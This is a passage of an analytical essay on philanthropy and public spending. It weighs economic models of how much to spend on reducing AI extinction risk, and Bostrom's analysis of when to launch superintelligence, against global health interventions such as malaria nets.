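AI also accounts for little of the package: Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list. Most of the rest would pay for pandemic preparations, including a network that would check wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. These preparations can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth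 $32 billion a year, more than the preparations would cost. Nobody can justify the AI spending in the same way, because there is no record of past AI disasters on which to base an estimate.

### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not ask governments for more than cost-benefit analysis supports, apart from what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose severe hardship on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes steeply and cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

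They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. Governments that follow cost-benefit analysis would already fund the most effective precautions, and each precaution reduces the risk left for the next one to prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 if an earlier measure has already halved the other chance.

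Government spending to protect people now alive would mainly leave out projects such as refuges, which do little for them. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund these projects based on what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more.

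They consider the plan realistic partly because US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. That reason has since weakened. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the Environmental Protection Agency will stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution.

### Jones's model of a selfish society

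In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a society should spend on AI safety if its members care only about themselves. He had earlier modeled how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the 2025 paper, he takes the development of AI as given and considers only the cost of making it safer.

The model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that does not happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, worth V. A factor β makes later years count slightly less. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

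u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that comes from consuming c. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs exactly as much satisfaction now as it adds in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the risk. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a rule for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

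s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of present consumption. An American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones combines this with a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low:

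0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On this quick calculation, the United States should spend about 1.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

The full model also specifies how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, no amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the results when he changes one assumption at a time.

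| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
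| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The result depends mainly on the size of the risk, the share of it that money can remove, the effectiveness of the spending and the value of life. These four factors multiply, so a low figure for one can cancel out a high figure for another. Timelines matter less, because the share to spend each year falls by only about two-fifths even when the danger is four times as far away.

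Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, either because the risk was small or because money did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is also zero.

The paper later became a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and the abstract of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) repeats the main conclusions. Jones was still giving the same results in January 2026, when he told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing this risk.

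### An inconsistency in the percentages

Jones's own figures do not support spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. After ten years, a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. GDP and consumption are equal in the model, so removing a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP. Spending can remove only half the risk, so the most anyone should pay is 0.6 years of GDP. But 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of the removable risk.

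The error appears to be in the units. The model counts the effect of ten years of safety spending but compares the value of life with one year of consumption, so it counts only a tenth of what people give up. Jones avoids this problem in the paper's introduction by spreading the value of removing a 1% risk over 10 or 20 years. This gives 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

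If we count the full cost, the baseline case no longer justifies any spending. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only 0.3 years of GDP. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys about 42 cents' worth of safety.

With Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending does become worthwhile once the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. If the risk is 5%, spending the same year of GDP lowers it by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 years of GDP, and the best choice is to spend about 8% of GDP a year. The median AI expert's 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is above the 2.4% threshold and the median superforecaster's 0.38% is far below it, though both forecasts cover a much longer period than the model does.

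Jones's very pessimistic assumption about effectiveness matters at least as much. The 80,000 Hours guess behind Lifland's estimate was that $3 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. In Jones's baseline, the first $3 billion removes about 1/300 as much. The quick calculation uses a different assumption about effectiveness, but including all ten years of cost also reduces the spending it supports by a factor of ten, to about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year. That is still about 50 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026.

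In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, or $1 trillion over ten years, was straightforward to justify. If an American life is worth $7.5 million by the end of the decade, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.04 percentage points. Many people who work on AI safety would expect $1 trillion to reduce the risk by much more than that, but they have no data that could settle the question.

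*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similarly large figure with a different method. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk. But they assume this would eliminate the risk entirely, while a real government can only reduce it and doesn't know by how much.

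### What governments actually pay

Governments may not value protection from extinction as highly as these calculations assume. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested this using US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She generously put the cost at $3 billion, and guessed that it had lowered the chance of a strike destroying the United States by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

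Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries can also leave the work to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The incentive to do this is probably stronger with AI, because a country that ignores the danger may also profit from building AI faster. Her calculation measures what one government has been willing to spend, and that government may be spending too little.

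Economists also question whether a lack of money is what limits AI safety. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so a model that treats safety as a separate purchase may leave out much of the cost. Gans writes in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, a larger research budget would achieve little.

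### Why passing a government's test is not enough for a donor

Under cost-benefit analysis, a government should fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs, and it can raise taxes to do so. A donor with a fixed sum has to consider what else the money could buy. The $10 million is how much Americans value preventing a death among themselves, while GiveWell's $5,500 is what it costs to prevent one in a much poorer country. Replying to an earlier version of Shulman's argument in 2022, Lifland liked the argument as a case for public spending but thought that people deciding how to use their own time and money should compare AI safety with the best opportunities anywhere in the world.

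Suppose that spending $10 billion on AI safety lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points.

| | US government | Donor who can give anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| People who count | 340 million | 8 billion |
| Lives saved in expectation | 34,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $294,000 | $12,500 |
| Most it should pay per life | $10 million | $5,500 |
| Verdict | Fund it | Buy nets |

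This is an excellent project for the government, with benefits 34 times its cost, but the donor should turn it down because $10 billion spent on bed nets at GiveWell's average price would save 1.8 million people.

The two tests differ by less than the gap between $10 million and $5,500, because Americans make up only about 4% of the people the project protects. A government that pays up to $10 million per American life is therefore paying up to $425,000 per life worldwide, which is 77 times the $5,500 price of saving a life with nets. At the $750,000 per American life implied by asteroid defence, it would pay up to about $32,000 per life worldwide, still nearly six times the price with nets.

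Shulman and Thornley's package falls in the same gap. On their cautious assumptions, it costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life saved worldwide. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the worldwide figure falls to $16,000, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. They don't estimate the effect of the AI part separately, so it could be more or less cost-effective than the package as a whole.

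This limits how far their argument supports merging Open Philanthropy's budgets. They expect a government that cares about its living citizens to fund most of what longtermists want because it can pay so much per life saved, but the most a near-termist donor should pay per life is much lower.

A near-termist donor might still pay to influence what governments do. Shulman and Thornley note that few citizens have a selfish reason to campaign for protection that everyone would share, so the campaigning is left to altruists. Suppose a $100 million campaign has a 10% chance of persuading the US government to fund the $10 billion project. The campaign then saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 of the donor's money per life. Taxpayers would pay for the project, but its benefits to them would exceed its cost.

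The 10% chance of success is invented for the example, and recent budgets give little reason for optimism. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained spending on asteroid defence for 2026 while cutting it for AI risk. At a 2% chance of success, the campaign would cost $6,250 per life saved, and the donor would do better to buy nets.

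## Whether concern for people now alive favours faster AI

A donor who counts only people now alive has to consider AI's possible benefits to them as well as its dangers. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths among people now alive. Such a donor also gives no weight to future generations, whose loss is a longtermist's main reason for waiting until AI is safe. Concern for people now alive may therefore be a reason to build AI sooner, even at considerable risk. The estimates of what it costs to save a present life through AI safety leave out these benefits and include only the dangers.

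### How much risk would growth and longer lives justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether society should use AI at all if it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

In his simplest version, each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of all future life at risk, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This eventually happens because the value people place on a year of life rises faster than their consumption as they get richer.

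How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich a person already is. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and an average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in either case.

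Jones then supposed that the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI, and calculated the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, raises it a great deal. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change how long people can expect to live. In his model, which discounts the future by 1% a year, a life is worth 50 years at the higher death rate and 67 at the lower one. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth as much as a certain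 50, so even someone who gained nothing from extra consumption would accept a risk of up to 25%.

Many estimates of the risk fall between the cutoff without the medical benefit and the cutoff with it. Someone with a γ of 2 who puts the risk at 10% should refuse AI if it only makes people richer, but accept it if it also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

The model also counts people born later, so it does not isolate the interests of people now alive. Lowering the discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI has no effect on the death rate. When AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations live longer too.

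But this compares using AI now with never using it. A longtermist who can wait for a safer version may get the longer lives without taking a 91% risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until research has lowered the danger. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he found cases where pausing was the best choice.

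### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In his paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of existing people matter. Some writers compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous heart operation, because the patient will eventually die without the operation.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

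(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but the result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, it raises life expectancy only when the risk is below 33%.

Waiting is usually better than either option, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

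| Chance that launching today kills everyone | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are short when safety research progresses quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. They are often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

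Launching at the best time can still be dangerous, which the table does not show. In the model, people should wait as long as another year's reduction in risk outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%, wherever it started. If it falls by 50% a year, they should launch at about 3%. A longtermist would find a 19% chance of extinction unacceptable when another decade of research could cut it to less than 7%.

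Bostrom also finds that discounting later years usually lengthens the best wait before launch, as does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Assuming a better quality of life after launch shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause before using it widely, usually for a few months or years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose such a system would normally arrive in ten years, the initial risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If people could choose the pace, they should build it at once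 and launch it after a pause of 1.3 years, almost nine years before it would normally have arrived.

He warns that a pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause later, and that one that only some countries observe may move the work to less careful developers. He considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

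### What a year's delay costs

A simpler calculation uses the actual number of deaths. Suppose that delaying AI by a year lowers the chance that it kills everyone by x percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves 80 million lives in expectation for each point. It also costs the lives of people who die that year and whom AI would have saved. The two are equal when

x = 0.78 × the share of deaths that AI would have prevented

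| Share of a year's deaths that AI would have prevented | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even x |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.39 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.08 points |

The benefit arrives only if AI goes well, so a 10% chance of catastrophe lowers each break-even figure by a tenth. Slow clinical trials matter less than they seem to, because delaying AI by a year still delays the cure by a year.

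For a donor who counts years of life, the break-even figures also depend on how long the people saved would live. If AI cures ageing, an 80-year-old gains as much as a child, and the figures in the table don't change. If AI gives the people it saves only another 10 years on average, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from everyone, the break-even figures fall to a quarter of those in the table.

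If someone puts the danger at 10%, a year's delay that removes a tenth of it lowers it by one percentage point. That is worth the wait even if AI would have prevented every death that year. At 3%, the same proportional reduction is 0.3 points, which justifies the wait only if AI would have prevented fewer than about two-fifths of those deaths. At the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, even removing the whole danger would not justify a year's delay if AI could prevent most deaths that year.

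Bostrom's constant death rate of one person in 40 a year gives roughly the right life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the near future. It implies 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At the actual death rate, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 6% or 7%, not 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting about ten years instead of eight months. Even without counting future generations, a careful version of the argument supports waiting longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

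### Is this a sound basis for decisions?

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and many readers objected to its moral starting point. Jan Kulveit commented that counting years of life misses much of what existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours haste. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive matters, and said it belonged in a separate analysis that he had not done.

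Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared the paper to advice for someone who wants to avoid death and does not care how many others die as a result. The reader thought society obviously should not make decisions this way. The reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

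Bostrom answered that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, and said philosophers often work out what a single position implies. He also doubted that governments take a broader view in practice, because they spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing harm to later generations and care relatively little about people in other countries.

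The critic accepted that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but pointed out that this is very different from indifference to extinction. A defender of the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That result shows that many people are not longtermists, but they might still refuse a 19% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance of longer lives.

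The case for haste depends on giving future people almost no weight. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Other objections apply even if only present people count. Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others questioned whether everyone would receive the new medicine. The second objection matters to near-termists who give to the poorest countries, because Bostrom's argument that the poor should favour an earlier launch works only if the benefits reach them.

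Several readers also thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to extend life. He tested what would happen if death rates fell without superintelligence and found that a longer wait for it would then be reasonable, but he did not estimate how likely such a fall was. In the discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

Open Philanthropy's near-termists were not committed to a person-affecting view, so they need not accept Bostrom's conclusions. Karnofsky once suggested counting future generations only up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the present population. If they counted up to that cap, the break-even x would fall to between a tenth and a hundredth of the figures in the table. A donor who distrusts speculative forecasts might also ignore the possibility of a cure for ageing. But they would then need a reason to take forecasts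 of extinction more seriously than forecasts of a cure, since no past cases support either.

### Work that makes AI safer and work that slows it

The benefits of AI count against a grant only if the grant would delay them. Research that makes a system safer without postponing it reduces the danger to people alive today and takes away none of the benefits. If AI can cure most diseases, safety research is worth even more, because a catastrophe would also destroy people's chance of living much longer.

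In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 20%, speeding up safety research so that the risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10% raises the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to 1,270. Faster safety research also makes a longer wait worthwhile, because each month of waiting reduces the risk more.

A campaign to pause AI has to pass the break-even test. So do taxes on data centres and restrictions on chip exports if they slow AI down, even when governments adopt them for other reasons. Many projects both improve safety and delay AI. For example, a required safety test may catch a dangerous system but may also hold back a safe one for months.

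Even a very short delay to AI could cancel the benefit of a safety grant that does as much good as malaria nets. Spending $1 billion on nets would save 182,000 people, roughly as many as die worldwide in 26 hours. If a $1 billion AI grant lowered the risk just enough to match the nets, delaying AI by 26 hours would cancel the whole benefit, assuming AI would have prevented every death. If AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths, a delay of 11 days would cancel it. No funder can predict a grant's effect on AI timelines that precisely, so for many grants, a near-termist who accepts these assumptions could not be sure whether the good outweighed the harm.

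The same arithmetic makes speeding up AI look attractive. A donor who could bring safe AI forward by 26 hours for $1 billion would do as much good as by spending the money on nets, as long as this did not raise the risk of extinction. If it raised that risk by just 0.002 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel most of the gain.

Safety research can also have different effects for the two kinds of donor if developers respond to it by launching sooner. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who mainly value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

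Suppose that in Bostrom's model the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and a grant immediately halves it to 25%. Developers who follow his rule still launch when the risk reaches 19%, but after about three years instead of nine. People now alive benefit because fewer of them die while waiting. A longtermist gets almost nothing for the money, because the chance of extinction at launch is unchanged. Real developers do not follow this rule exactly, but competition may also push them to use safety improvements to launch sooner.

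### Where near-termists and longtermists would part

MacAskill anticipated this disagreement in his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He warned that people who cared about AI without being longtermists might become "AI-accelerationists" if they thought the danger was small compared with what AI could do for their own generation. He described accelerationism as common in Silicon Valley. Bostrom's paper shows that believing AI would greatly extend their lives could be enough to make them accelerationists, even if they didn't think the danger was small.

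The two kinds of donor would still agree on many grants. Both should want research that makes AI less dangerous without slowing it, provided developers do not cancel out the safety gain by launching earlier. Both could also support a short pause before a powerful system is widely used, since such a pause is often beneficial in Bostrom's model.

Longtermists and donors who count only people now alive differ most over longer delays. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future beings, a longtermist should accept losing 62 million lives to a year's delay if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.00006 percentage points. A donor who counts only people now alive, and who expects AI to prevent every death, should accept the delay only if it lowers that chance by more than 0.78 points. If a treaty delayed AI for a year and lowered the risk by 0.2 points,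 the longtermist should pay to promote it and the other donor should pay to stop it.

The claim that donors focused on people alive today and donors focused on future generations would fund the same AI grants is therefore most plausible for technical safety research, and much less plausible for attempts to slow AI down. A funder that merged its budgets for the two groups would still have to decide how much weight future people deserve before it could judge a campaign to pause AI development.

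## What short timelines do to the value of global health work

The estimates of cost per life don't account for how AI might change the value of a malaria net. A child who sleeps under a net bought today will grow up while AI develops, so short timelines could change what the net is worth. In 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined an increasingly common claim that AI makes work on other causes useless, or nearly so. Its researchers considered three arguments for the claim: AI may soon solve the problems charities work on if it does what people want, it may kill everyone the charities help if it doesn't, or it may change the world so much that donors should keep their money until they can see the result. The researchers thought that AI should affect how donors judge particular projects, but that none of these arguments justified dismissing whole causes.

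### AI might end malaria first

The Against Malaria Foundation will not be needed once malaria is gone. Rethink Priorities replied that even if AI solves a problem in five years, the five years of progress before then still count. Nets work quickly enough for this to matter. The $276 million grant that Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August will buy about 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the foundation will hand out between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths. If the nets go out at an even pace and each one protects people for two years, then by the end of 2029 the grant would have provided two-thirds of its protection, even if AI wiped out malaria at that point.

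Before a discovery can end a disease, someone also has to make it practical, manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it. Rethink Priorities expected these steps to slow progress even if AI did the science very well. Effective HIV treatments already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. Rethink Priorities cited an estimate that political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Nets are also proven, but without the August grant, 10 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the coming campaigns.

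In 2026, Deena Mousa, who works on global health priorities at Coefficient Giving, described similar obstacles. In one of her scenarios, AI produces decades of biological progress in a few years, and the main difficulty becomes getting treatments approved and delivered to the poor. In another, AI speeds up drug discovery greatly but clinical trials and manufacturing much less. Poor countries need years to build trial sites and regulators, so funders would have to start early.

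Rethink Priorities suggested asking what kinds of progress a cause needs, whether AI is good at them, and whether opponents can use AI too. By these criteria, malaria looks fairly easy for AI, because no industry will use AI to oppose malaria control. Farm animal welfare looks harder, because AI could make meat without animals much cheaper but could also make factory farms more profitable. One reader thought the researchers had underestimated how quickly companies could replace animal products, since investors could build many factories at once. One of the researchers agreed that building the factories was not the main obstacle, but still expected social and legal barriers to stop people from switching.

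### How much extinction risk takes from a life saved

If AI killed everyone, it would also kill the children saved by bed nets. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a worldwide nuclear war would also undo most charitable work, yet few people conclude that donors should fund only its prevention. It cited Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is one in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and one in 10 from AI, and called this a difference in degree, not in kind. A hundredfold difference is still a very good reason to spend more on AI risk than on nuclear risk. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe leaves most of a net's value intact, because nine times out of ten the child grows up as expected.

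Take a child whom a net saves at age two and who can expect 60 more years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in exactly 10 years, and no danger after that. The child's expected years are then

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55

If saving a child's life adds 60 years, a 10% chance of extinction in 10 years lowers the expected gain to 55 years, a loss of 8%. A 50% chance lowers it to 35 years, a loss of 42%. At $5,500 per life saved, a year of life costs $92 with no extinction risk, $100 with a 10% risk and $157 with a 50% risk. If extinction in 10 years were certain, a year would cost $550.

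One participant in *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* suggested a shortcut: add the yearly risk of doom to the annual rate at which a charity evaluator discounts later benefits. A 20% chance of doom within 20 years would add roughly one percentage point. This overstates the loss if the danger is temporary. For example, a 10% chance of doom within 10 years is also about 1% a year. If the danger then ends, a child who would otherwise live 60 more years can expect about 55, but applying the 1% rate to all 60 years gives about 45.

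A higher chance of extinction strengthens the case for AI safety far more than it weakens the case for bed nets. If the chance rises from 10% to 50%, and each dollar spent on AI safety still removes the same share of the risk, that dollar saves five times as many people. A net loses a little over a third of its value. Together, these changes raise the value of AI safety relative to nets almost eightfold.

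Readers of Rethink Priorities' analysis objected that it had answered the wrong question. One said that people usually favour AI work because they think it matters much more than other causes, which could be true even if the other work kept all its value. Another worried that people would ask only whether AI makes their present work useless, when they should ask whether they could do substantially more good elsewhere. The researchers replied that they had chosen a narrower question because comparing whole causes was too big a project, and that they doubted AI work always does more good.

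A third reader proposed a more moderate claim, that AI lowers the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%, which could still justify moving a lot of money. The researchers agreed that AI could remove much of the value of many projects, but they did not want a new rule of thumb because AI could also make some work more valuable. For example, if more people learn from AI how to make biological weapons, controls on the ingredients become more important.

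The readers were right that the choice between nets and AI safety depends mainly on what AI safety work achieves. A loss of 8%, or even 42%, in the value of nets is small compared with the range of estimates for AI safety's cost per life saved, which run from a few dollars to more than $12,000.

### Longer lives for the survivors

These figures are based on survivors living an ordinary lifespan. If AI improves medicine, a child saved today may gain far more than 60 years. The table shows the child's expected remaining years if survivors live an ordinary lifespan, if AI adds 20 years to each life, and if survivors have a one-in-ten chance of living another 1,000 years.

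| Chance of extinction in 10 years | Ordinary lives | 20 extra years | One-in-ten chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 154 |
| 10% | 55 | 73 | 140 |
| 50% | 35 | 45 | 82 |

Even a small chance of a very long life can offset the risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, survivors need only a 0.6% chance of living another 1,000 years to bring the child's expected years back to 60. If it is 50%, they need a chance of about 5%.

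Much longer lives would weaken the case for bed nets relative to AI safety, because nets would lose the advantage of saving mostly young children. If everyone who survived could live another 1,000 years, a 50-year-old would lose about as much in a catastrophe as a child would.

The prospect of longer lives matters more for the choice between global health programmes. Cleo Nardo compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with giving $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. Nardo measures how much each option raises the logarithm of a person's total lifetime welfare, and assumes that superintelligent AI, if it comes, will arrive in 50 years, let people live to 1,000 and make each year 1,000 times better. If it never comes, the cash does 2.5 times as much good as saving the child. If it has a 50% chance of coming, saving the child does about twice as much good as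 the cash, because a higher income before AI arrives adds almost nothing to such a long and good life.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out extinction. It also assumes that a single gift doubles a person's welfare for life, or until AI arrives, which greatly overstates the benefit of cash. But the general point doesn't depend on those numbers. If AI makes everyone rich, people will need today's cash less, but only those still alive can benefit.

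One reader replied that with such AI, people might create as many happy people as they wanted, so a donor who cares about total happiness would have no special reason to keep today's children alive. Nardo answered that killing 1,000 infants would be bad even if their parents later had 1,000 more. Donors with a person-affecting view would agree, as would many people with no theory of population ethics.

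### Waiting until the changes are clear

If AI is about to transform technology, prices and politics, a donor might do better to invest the money now and choose projects later. Rethink Priorities answered that there is always some case for waiting, because more information is always coming. A cause that stops work also loses staff and knowledge it will need later. And much of today's AI safety work may be irrelevant to future systems, so the argument for waiting applies to that work too.

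The researchers also questioned whether one event would change everything at once. They cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would end, civilisation would collapse, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important. One failed forecast about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to keep some plans that assume a slower transition.

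A donor who would otherwise buy bed nets has an especially strong reason not to wait, because a better plan in 2035 cannot help a child who dies of malaria in 2027. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lets the donor save enough additional people later to make up for those who die in the meantime.

### Fast and slow interventions

Programmes differ in how much good they do before AI could change the world. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, divided them into "fast" ones, which help at once and then stop, and "slow" ones, which keep helping for many years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Pain relief is fast, and education and animal welfare laws are slow. Cash transfers do much of their good within a few years, while growth policy and medical research may take decades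 to pay off.

Bed nets are harder to classify because they prevent deaths within two or three years, but a child who survives gains years of life over many decades. A donor who counts deaths prevented would class nets as fast, while one who counts only the years people live before AI arrives would class them as slow.

Cook built a model in which a funder's money earns interest until the funder spends it. The good done in each year is

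(good from that year's fast spending + good still coming from earlier slow spending) × chance that AGI has not yet arrived

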